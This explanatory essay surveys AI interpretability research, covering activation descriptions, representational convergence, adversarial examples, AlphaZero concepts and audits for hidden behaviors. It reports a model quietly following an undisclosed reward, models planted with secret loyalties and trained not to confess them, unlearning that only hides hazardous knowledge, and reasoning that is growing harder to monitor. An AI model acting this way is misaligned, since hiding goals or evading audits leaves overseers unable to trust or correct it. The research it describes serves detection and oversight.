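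Other researchers are trying to make the descriptions more accurate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) adds a stage of training based on preferences between descriptions. Dingeto instead changes the model under study, training small extra predictors along with it so that chosen information stays easy to read from its activations. An ordinary probe can then check a description against the activations. On the small model Pythia-160M, this probe ranked true claims above false ones 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the extra training. The probe still worked when an adversary edited the descriptions to be false but score well on reconstruction. However, it can check only information that the developers chose in advance.

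For everything else, the best available check is to change the model's state and see how its behavior changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing the descriptions. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

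The edit shows that the state affects the model's choice, but Šekrst and Geld note that it doesn't show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a tendency toward even numbers, because the edit would have the same effect in all three cases. Further experiments could distinguish some of these possibilities. If the researchers added the same difference while the model explained the formula to someone else, a tendency toward even numbers shouldn't affect the explanation, but a record of the instructions should.

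## Does training on human data give a model human concepts?

Naming a model's concepts would be much easier if it shared most of them with people. A researcher who read "spider" from the model's activations could then assume that it counts roughly the same animals as spiders as people do, and treats the same ones as typical.

It is reasonable to expect a model trained on human text to learn human concepts. Writers choose their words partly by whether something is a contract, a promise or a threat. A model that tracks those distinctions predicts the text better, so training moves the weights toward tracking them. For example, if a text reads "She showed the lease to her lawyer, who pointed out that the", a model that groups leases with other contracts can use what it has learned about contracts to predict "clause" or "landlord".

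Even if the argument is right, a model might track a distinction by different means from people, and so classify unusual cases differently. It might also track distinctions that people don't draw, if those distinctions help with prediction.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable networks are becoming alike in how they represent the world, whatever kind of data they train on. On this view, photographs and texts both reflect the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should arrive at the same statistical picture of it. People learn from that world too, so one might expect models to form concepts close to human ones.

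Huh and colleagues give three reasons why different models converge on similar representations. Each additional task rules out some ways of representing the data, so few remain for a model that handles many tasks. A larger model is more likely to find the best of these. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which keeps large models from settling on complicated ones of their own.

The hypothesis is awkward to test because two models' activations have no common format. One model may use 768 numbers and another 4,096, and the numbers don't correspond. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items each model places close together. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia, gave the images to image models and the captions to language models, and listed each item's ten nearest neighbors in each model. The score for one item is

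overlap = items on both lists / 10

and the score for two models is the average over all items, at whichever pair of layers matches best. If two of the image model's ten neighbors for a lighthouse are also among the language model's ten for its caption, the overlap is 0.2. Two unrelated layers would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

Better language models had more neighbors in common with image models, including image models trained without text. But the score only reached 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbors in ten matched. Huh and colleagues did not settle whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

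They also worked out what the shared picture would look like in a simplified world. For one family of training methods, the similarity between two things ends up, apart from a constant, as

similarity = log( P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) )

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Suppose red, orange and teal each appear in 10 percent of scenes. If red and orange appear together in 2 percent, their similarity is log(0.02/0.01), or about 0.69. If red and teal appear together in 0.5 percent, theirs is about −0.69. Pixels and words give the same values, provided that every event in the world has exactly one picture and one description. Huh and colleagues computed color similarities in this way from small photographs. The resulting layout roughly matched both the one that language models learn from text and the arrangement of colors in human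 perception.

Real pictures and descriptions each leave out information the other can convey. No caption conveys everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions improved the agreement between language and image models, as one would expect if missing information were part of the reason they differ.

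Some critics object to the hypothesis itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that events in the world aren't a representation, so representations can't converge to them. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the similarity measures also can't determine what a representation is about. Two networks that both place airliners next to silver railway cars would score as highly similar, even if neither has a concept of an airplane.

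### What still converges after the corrections

Most of the later dispute is about measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can appear to agree more just because they are larger. Wider models have longer vectors, and even unrelated long vectors score well above zero on some similarity measures. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024.

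To correct for this, they shuffled the items, so that a lighthouse might be paired with the caption for a violin, and recomputed the best score many times. The score that only about 5 percent of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, an observed score of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.07.

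Gröger and colleagues then retested 204 pairs of language and image models. One of their measures, CKA, compares the similarities among all the items at once. On this measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure that compares each item's nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

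Even agreement on neighbors depends on the size of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 test items but looked for their neighbors among as many as 15 million others. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car has only a few other vehicles near it, so both models pick those. In a large one, the image model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same car model.

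Pairs of models of the same kind kept agreeing as the collection grew, so its size alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement between image and language models also held steady when the neighborhood grew with the collection, to 1 percent of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed this gap.

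In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that switching from the neighbor test to CKA changes two things at once. The neighbor test is local and uses only which items are neighbors, whereas CKA is global and also depends on distances. They built a global test that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest network of links joining all 1,024 items, then counted the links each pair of models shared. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more.

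Next they required the lengths of shared links to match as well, after rescaling each model's distances to a common size. A shared link earned

credit = exp(−|log(length in model A / length in model B)| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. The table shows how much credit a link gets if its two lengths differ by 10 percent, and how much of the original agreement remained across the 204 pairs.

| τ | Credit for a 10 percent difference | Agreement left, nearest neighbors | Agreement left, shortest network |
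| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The advantage of larger models faded as the matching became stricter, both for nearest neighbors and for the shortest network. This is more informative than the drop in scores, which stricter matching causes by definition.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the shortest network is less global than it looks, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. These links made up about 88 percent of the shared links in the pairs they studied. They also found that, for the LLaMA-1 models, the calibration itself turned a positive trend of 0.68 between model size and CKA into a negative one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its direction, so they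 regard global convergence as an open question.

None of these groups disputes that image and language models agree on broad categories far more often than chance. This supports the idea that learning from the same world leads to similar concepts. But developers often care about finer distinctions, such as the one between a letter of intent and a contract, and the evidence that models share those is weak.

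Rare concepts are a further problem. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found that language models and text embedding models represent common English words more similarly than rare ones. Its results suggest that the noise in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times as much noise. Sparse autoencoders also differ most in their rare features.

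### Agreement with people

All of these measurements compare models with one another. Two models could agree perfectly and both group things differently from people.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with human judgments from three 1970s psychology studies. The studies covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and recorded how typical of its category people judged each item to be. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

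The team used an algorithm to sort each model's vectors for the items into as many groups as people use, then compared those groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.45 for their input vectors and about 0.55 at their best layer. Model size made little difference, and BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Static word vectors also did about as well as modern language models, so much of this agreement seems to come from which words occur near each other.

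To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how similar a model's vector for each item, such as "robin", is to its vector for the category, such as "bird", then checked whether the similarities ranked the items as people do. BERT's correlation with the human ratings was 0.38, and most models that generate text scored below 0.15. The layers that were best at separating categories did worse on typicality than the input vectors. The team concludes that models' category boundaries roughly match people's, but that items within a category are organized differently.

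The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The similarity between two vectors is a crude test of typicality, because a model could hold the information in another form and use it only when a text requires it. The team also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors outsiders can't read. Another 2025 study, mentioned earlier, found much of the structure of human concepts in representations learned from text, so the answer seems to depend partly on how researchers test for it.

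Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress the world more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by adding the information the categories carry about individual items to the spread of the vectors within each category, and a lower total is better. The models' groups always scored better than the human categories. This is weak evidence about how people and models think, though, because the algorithm that formed the groups minimizes the spread of the vectors, while people formed their categories for other purposes.

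### Distinctions that people do not draw

Models can also learn distinctions from human-labeled data that the people who supplied the labels can't see. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a dog can look unchanged to a person while an image classifier labels it "cat". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers make such mistakes because they respond to real patterns in the data, which predict the label well but are fragile and make no sense to people.

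In one experiment, researchers built a training set whose labels would look wrong to a person. They altered each photograph slightly so that an existing classifier put it in a different category, then relabeled it with that category. A photograph of a dog, for example, could be changed imperceptibly and labeled "cat". In one version they chose the new category at random, so the labels had no useful connection to what people could see. In the other, they always replaced a given category with the same wrong one, so every dog was labeled "cat".

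"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers altered photographs of dogs very slightly, so that a network classified them as cats, and then labeled them "cat". They did the same with other classes, giving each one the label of another. A new network trained only on the altered photographs classified many normal photographs correctly. A person who learned from the altered photographs would call every dog a cat. The new network must have picked up the tiny alterations, and what it learned from them also held for real cats.

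A made-up example shows how a pattern can be both informative and invisible. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter in cat pictures than in dog pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody could see the difference in one pixel. But if a network adds up all the pixels, the cat total is higher by

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

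while the total varies with a standard deviation of only

0.1 × √10,000 = 10

The average total brightness of the cat pictures is ten standard deviations from that of the dog pictures, so the network can separate them almost perfectly. Darkening every pixel of a cat picture by 0.01 moves its total brightness to the dog average, but a person wouldn't notice the change.

When Ilyas and colleagues removed such patterns from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training data. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of these results, explains that this happens because both networks have learned the same pattern from the world, one that people don't use.

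The 2020 study also describes experiments in which people guessed how a computer would label adversarial images. They did better than chance on most of the images, so at least some of the patterns in them are not completely alien to people. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use predictive patterns in the data from *adversarial bugs*, which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. A developer who finds a bizarre mistake therefore can't assume that an unfamiliar concept caused it. But bugs can't explain why a network trained on altered pictures recognizes normal ones, because a blind spot in the old network's weights wouldn't help the new network recognize real cats.

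### New words for unfamiliar concepts

If models and people divide up the world differently, existing words may describe poorly what models have learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume this difference in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. In their view, some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even the shared ones would differ on close inspection.

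Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI described in 2017, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive. They would label its concept "sentiment" with a small M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. McDermott advised calling a program's main loop G0034 for much the same reason.

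Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models grow. They think adversarial examples will probably persist, and they note that one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically change a model's response. They also expect machines with superhuman abilities to widen the gap, because those abilities are by definition things people don't yet know how to do. People who expect the gap to close point to models' progress from barely coherent paragraphs to poems and working code.

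The argument from adversarial examples holds up well. The invisible patterns in photographs improve accuracy, so training a larger network for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using them. The argument from superhuman ability is weaker. Superhuman performance widens the gap between a model's concepts and ours only if it comes from new concepts, and not just from speed or fewer mistakes. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, but it has no concepts that people lack. The convergence results don't settle the question in the optimists' favor, because Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement between language and image models levels off among recent language models.

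Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can express any concept that lacks its own word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for every concept, but think it would be hopelessly clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

With this reply, Hewitt and colleagues concede more than their paper's title suggests. If a long description is enough, people *can* understand the concept in their existing vocabulary, and a new word is a convenience, though perhaps a very large one. Nor does a new word bring understanding, as they say themselves. Researchers still have to run the same experiments to find out what the machine's version of sentiment covers, whatever they call it. The better argument for a new word is that it stops researchers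 from assuming they already know what the concept covers.

One method teaches a language model a new word without changing the model's existing weights. A language model looks up a vector for each word it reads, and the method trains only the new word's vector, using examples of preferred responses. One such word stood for the length of a response and another for variety, and putting them in a prompt produced responses of the desired length or more varied ones. A third word stood for the model's own notion of a good response. Only this third word helps people learn about one of the model's concepts, since the other two convey human concepts to the model.

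*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) also asked models what their new words meant. The researchers trained one word to produce incorrect answers, starting from the vector for the ordinary word "single". When they asked the model questions such as what kinds of responses the word describes, its replies indicated that the answers would be wrong. Not every question worked for every word, so they had another model, Gemini, summarize the replies to a whole questionnaire. For responses that had to meet two or three requirements at once, combining new words worked better than giving a few examples in the prompt, especially for a complex concept they called "likely".

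For incorrect answers, the researchers could tell that the model's description was right because they knew what they had trained the word to do. If nobody had described a concept, they would have to test the model's description of it like any other label.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Yet a 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues, quoted in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, found a broad range of human chess concepts in its network. Some of the overlap between people and machines must therefore come from working on the same problem rather than from human data, which fits the Platonic idea.

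Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not have. The program combines a neural network with a search that tries out sequences of moves. The researchers compared the activations for the sequence it preferred with those for sequences it rejected, and looked for a direction *v* such that

*v* · (activation in the preferred sequence) ≥ *v* · (activation in a rejected sequence)

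at every step. The dot stands for a reading along the direction. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest entries in total, which favors directions that use few numbers. They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be advanced ones.

To filter the candidates, they first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of the network that rarely chose AlphaZero's moves and trained it on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept if this student improved on new positions of the same kind and outperformed a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To test for novelty, they compared the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activations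 on the same number from top human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those in the human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

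| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move clever. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

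The lesson failed for another concept, which involved gaining space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected the corresponding move in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be harder or need more examples.

The percentages are based on few puzzles. Three of the players attempted 12 puzzles per phase and the fourth attempted 16. Together they answered 13 of 52 correctly before the lessons and 24 of 52 afterwards. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and no comparison group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just got a better feel for what AlphaZero tends to play. The researchers had made this comparison for the student network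 but not for people. However, the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

Even so, the study is reasonable evidence that people can learn some concepts that a machine formed without human data, though it gives little indication of how many. The filter kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, and those shown to the grandmasters seem close to what they already knew. Provoking a pawn move and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. The new part seemed to be how AlphaZero combined such ideas and when it ignored the usual rules, such as bringing the king to safety early.

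The players also learned from positions and solutions, without being given new words or definitions. This is encouraging for teaching, but it doesn't establish what each concept means, because a different concept could recommend the same moves in the test positions.

People can also describe a concept without being able to use it. In the made-up example of the cats and dogs, anyone can understand the rule about adding up the brightness of 10,000 pixels, but nobody can apply it by looking at a picture. The grandmasters could use AlphaZero's ideas because a chess position has at most 32 pieces, all in plain view. Developers who can describe an image classifier's unfamiliar concepts exactly may still need a computer to apply many of them.

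## Knowing some concepts and knowing that none is missing

Schut and colleagues found a few chess concepts in AlphaZero that seem to be new to people, but their search couldn't show how many others the network contains. One well-tested example is enough to show that a model has a concept. To show that a model has *no* concept of a certain kind, such as one for deceiving its users, developers have to know something about the whole model:

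presence: some part of the model carries concept C

absence: no part of the model carries any concept of kind K

To show that a model lacks a concept, developers must check every unit and combination of units, because a concept can be spread over many neurons that look harmless individually. They also need correct labels. If a unit labeled "persuasion" really tracks deception, a search for deception will miss it. The labels must also hold for inputs nobody has tried, since a unit could track politeness in all the test text and something else in a kind of text the test left out.

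### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose a team picks 3,000 units at random from a network with a million and finds none of kind K. If a share *p* of all the units were of that kind, the chance of finding none would be about

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

For *p* = 0.001 this is about 0.05, so the team can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.1 percent of the units are of kind K. But 0.1 percent of a million is 1,000 units. Ruling out smaller numbers takes a lot more work:

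| Units of kind K among a million | Units to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Small numbers of units matter because a model may need only a few for something important. Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each of 15 of the 18 facts they tested, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their two November papers. A random sample of 3,000 neurons from a model with 460,000, about the size they worked with, would miss all 44 about 75 percent of the time and all 273 about 17 percent of the time.

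The calculation also assumes that the team recognizes every unit of kind K it inspects. If it recognizes only half of them, inspecting 3,000 units is about as informative as inspecting 1,500 without error, and the limit doubles to 2,000 units in a million.

Real searches usually aren't random samples. Amodei reported in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and guessed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If the 30 million were a random 3 percent of a billion, finding none of kind K among them would suggest that the model contains at most about 100. But sparse autoencoders tend to find common concepts first, and different runs disagree most about rare ones. The missing 97 percent probably contains most of the rare concepts, so the formula is falsely reassuring here. Because the billion is a guess, the fraction found is also unknown.

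### Tests with planted answers

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts to check a search against. Researchers can partly get around this by planting something in a model and seeing whether others can find it.

Anthropic tried this in an exercise that Amodei describes. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging evidence that such tools can help in an investigation, but weak evidence about how often they would, because the teams knew there was a flaw to find and developers of a new model don't know whether there is one.

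In one of the larger tests that followed, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to some country. The models don't disclose these behaviors when asked directly. An AI investigator with various tools then tried to find them. The most useful tools improved the questioning by having other models write a wide range of prompts for the model under investigation.

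The difficulty of the audit depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made auditing harder still. A detection rate from one such test may therefore not apply to a flaw that arose in another way.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether reading a model's neurons helps an auditor find what the model has learned. According to 凤凰网, they collected 68 adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Fifty-eight contained a hidden behavior, such as belief in a false fact or an assumption about the user's gender, and ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the models without knowing what each had learned. It examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

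The auditor was right 40 percent of the time when it had only the model's outputs. It was right 61 percent of the time when it could also push the model along the main direction in which the extra training had changed it, and 75 percent when it could read the neurons as well. One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only in 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared, but the auditor that could read the neurons still identified it all three times.

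A little arithmetic shows what a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance beforehand that a model has a hidden behavior, that an auditor who misses one reports the model as clean, and that the auditor never accuses a clean model. If *r* is the detection rate, then

chance of a hidden behavior after a clean audit = 0.2 × (1 − *r*) / (0.2 × (1 − *r*) + 0.8)

| The auditor's tools | Detection rate | Chance left after a clean audit |
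| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 40% | 13% |
| Outputs and pushes | 61% | 9% |
| Outputs, pushes and neurons | 75% | 6% |

A clean audit by the best auditor would cut the risk from 20 to 6 percent. Three clean audits would cut it to about 0.4 percent if their errors were independent, but an auditor that misses a behavior once will probably miss it again with the same tools.

Even these figures come from favorable conditions. Shone and Dunlap's neuron method compares a retrained model with the version before retraining, and the neurons appear to keep their functions, so the changes are fairly easy to interpret. A developer who trains a model from scratch has no clean earlier version to compare it with.

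Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* reports that models given extra training on a narrow topic represent that topic very prominently. This held across three model families with 1 to 32 billion weights. The paper warns that such models may be a poor stand-in for models with broader training.

In every test of this kind, including the one in which natural language autoencoders helped auditors find a planted flaw, somebody had to think of the behavior before planting it. The detection rates therefore measure how often auditors find things people can think of, and they can't be extended with any confidence to concepts that have no human description.

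### Missing behavior and missing knowledge

Developers sometimes try to remove a concept or a body of knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, through further training called *unlearning*. They usually check the result by asking the model questions on the subject and seeing whether its score has fallen.

Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning and concluded that most of the methods seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. On the ordinary test, where a model picks A, B, C or D, some models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they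 had answered correctly before unlearning.

Other researchers reached a similar conclusion by prompting models. According to the Microsoft Research post *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a model can appear to have forgotten something in standard tests but not when given different questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3 percent of tests, though the typical rate was lower.

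Hiding an answer still has some value because it stops many people from getting it. But a developer who sees a low score can conclude only that the model doesn't give the answer under the test's conditions. Similarly, the model that talks about Israeli food in 2027 had learned that behavior but didn't show it on any prompt in the audit.

The opposite mistake is also possible. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. Someone reading that answer would see an ordinary error, with no sign that a particular piece of knowledge was unavailable.

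Looking inside the model is better than relying on its answers, but an internal test can also miss a concept that is there. A simple probe can't read whether exactly one party has signed a contract if the network stores the two signatures separately, and the Jacobian lens showed no numbers while a model was keeping track of line length. In both cases the information was there in a form the method couldn't read. To claim that a concept is absent, a team needs to show that its method would have found it in any form the model might plausibly use. Planting the same knowledge in several ways and checking that the method finds it each time would be a reasonable start.

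### Descriptions outside their test data

In the November 2026 post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters questioned whether recent descriptions of neurons meet the third requirement, that labels hold for new inputs.

Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that gives some reason for doubt, because its explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Rare triggers are a particular problem. If a neuron has a second function triggered by a phrase that appears once in 100 billion tokens, a collection of 10 billion tokens has about a 90 percent chance of not containing the phrase. A description based on that collection would then omit the second function and still pass every test on the collection.

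testingthewaters proposes some harder material. One suggestion is to invent a random process with a hidden state, give the model a list of recent observations from it, and ask for the next one. The model has to learn the pattern from the prompt, so it can't rely on having met it in training. Other suggestions include strange tokens that make models behave oddly, and documents that developers emphasize in later training, such as a constitution (a text that sets out how a model should behave). The post also offers a simple standard: an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

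That is a good standard, and many impressive-looking descriptions might fail it. Someone who reads a recipe can predict that the model will mention flour, so describing a neuron as "baking ingredients" adds little to the prediction. The neuron readings for the model with the hidden interest in Israeli food meet the standard, because nothing in the prompts pointed to that interest.

The Goodfire team can partly reply by pointing to the new texts that Tigges and colleagues' AI agents wrote to make neurons fire unusually strongly. But these agents were looking for stronger examples of what each neuron's description already covered. A tougher test would reward agents for finding texts that make a neuron fire when its description predicts it won't. The post acknowledges that some of the work probably transfers to large AI companies' private models.

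The objection weakens claims that a concept is absent more than claims that one is present. If a neuron for Colorado also responds unexpectedly to gibberish, the model still has a neuron that responds to Colorado. But if a team has inspected every neuron and found none that concerns deception, one unexpected response to an unusual prompt could overturn that finding.

In October 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked for interpretability to do something harder and predict thoughts that differ from human ones. When a researcher labels a unit "spider" and correctly predicts that the model will mention eight legs, part of the success may come from what the researcher knows about spiders. Human knowledge can't help in that way when the prediction is that the model will do something no person would do.

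A few results come close. The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating someone who wrote in English as a native Russian speaker, which a human reader of the prompt wouldn't have guessed. But the researchers had already seen the Russian answers, so they were diagnosing the behavior rather than predicting it. The experiment with relabeled dog photographs is better evidence, because its researchers predicted that a network could learn about real cats from pictures that look like dogs to a person, and it did. But they had no description of the pattern that a person could use, and the network was an image classifier, which is much simpler than a chatbot.

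Many useful investigations, such as a bank checking whether its model uses the human concept of religion, don't require anyone to predict a model's unfamiliar concepts. That requirement is reasonable for someone who claims to know that a model contains nothing dangerous and unfamiliar, because the claim is about the concepts for which human intuition is least reliable.

### How much knowledge is enough

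In 2025 Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei compared the longer-term aim to a brain scan, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would then treat the problems and scan the model again.

Finding most of a model's problems doesn't require a complete list of its concepts, just as a scan can reveal a tumor without identifying every cell. But unless the problems were planted deliberately, it is hard to tell whether a team has found most of them, because the total is unknown. If a team has found 25 problems, that is most of them if there are 30, but very few if there are 1,000.

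Biologists have a way to estimate the size of an animal population they can't count, and auditors could borrow it. Suppose one team finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. If the teams search independently and every problem is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 different problems, so about five remain. However, if both teams use the same tools, they will tend to find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low.

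As of December 2026, the 75 percent detection rate for planted behaviors is the result closest to the 2027 goal. Detecting most problems is arguably already possible for small changes to a model whose earlier version is available. No comparable result exists for unplanted problems in a newly trained frontier model.

The main long-term project of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that over the past year the team moved toward work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behavior to its causes.

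One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, including breaking into other people's computer systems, and investigators want to know what led to them.

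Google DeepMind's team made a similar change earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and judges progress by experiment.

Barez and colleagues describe six orientations in interpretability, including the pragmatic approach and the ambitious one, which aims at complete understanding. They list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the field's risks, and warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete knowledge may fail unexpectedly. A pragmatic researcher can accept this and still do useful work without claiming to guarantee safety.

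Researchers also disagree about how much they already know. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay about clean neurons little more than a hunch.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of neurons in an open model have one main job could both be roughly right, though they seem to conflict. Someone could name almost every component in a radio and still be unable to explain how it picks out a station, because that depends on how the components work together. It is also unclear what a percentage of a model's inner workings would count, so Hilton's figure is better read as a judgment than as a measurement.

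How much a developer needs to know depends on the task. To trace a known fault, such as the Russian answers, a team can stop once it has found the cause and checked that fixing it works. Monitoring requires more knowledge, because a monitor that looks for known signs of deception may catch many cases but will miss deception by a route the team hasn't discovered. Under the pragmatic approach, the team needs to know only the routes to deception, not every concept in the model, but it still has to ask whether any routes are missing.

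A team trying to certify that a model has no secret loyalty has the hardest task, because no single discovery would settle the question. It can still report what it searched, how often the same search finds secret loyalties that other people have planted, and how they planted them. The planting method matters because Sheshadri and colleagues found large differences between training methods, and nobody knows which method's results an accidental loyalty would most resemble.
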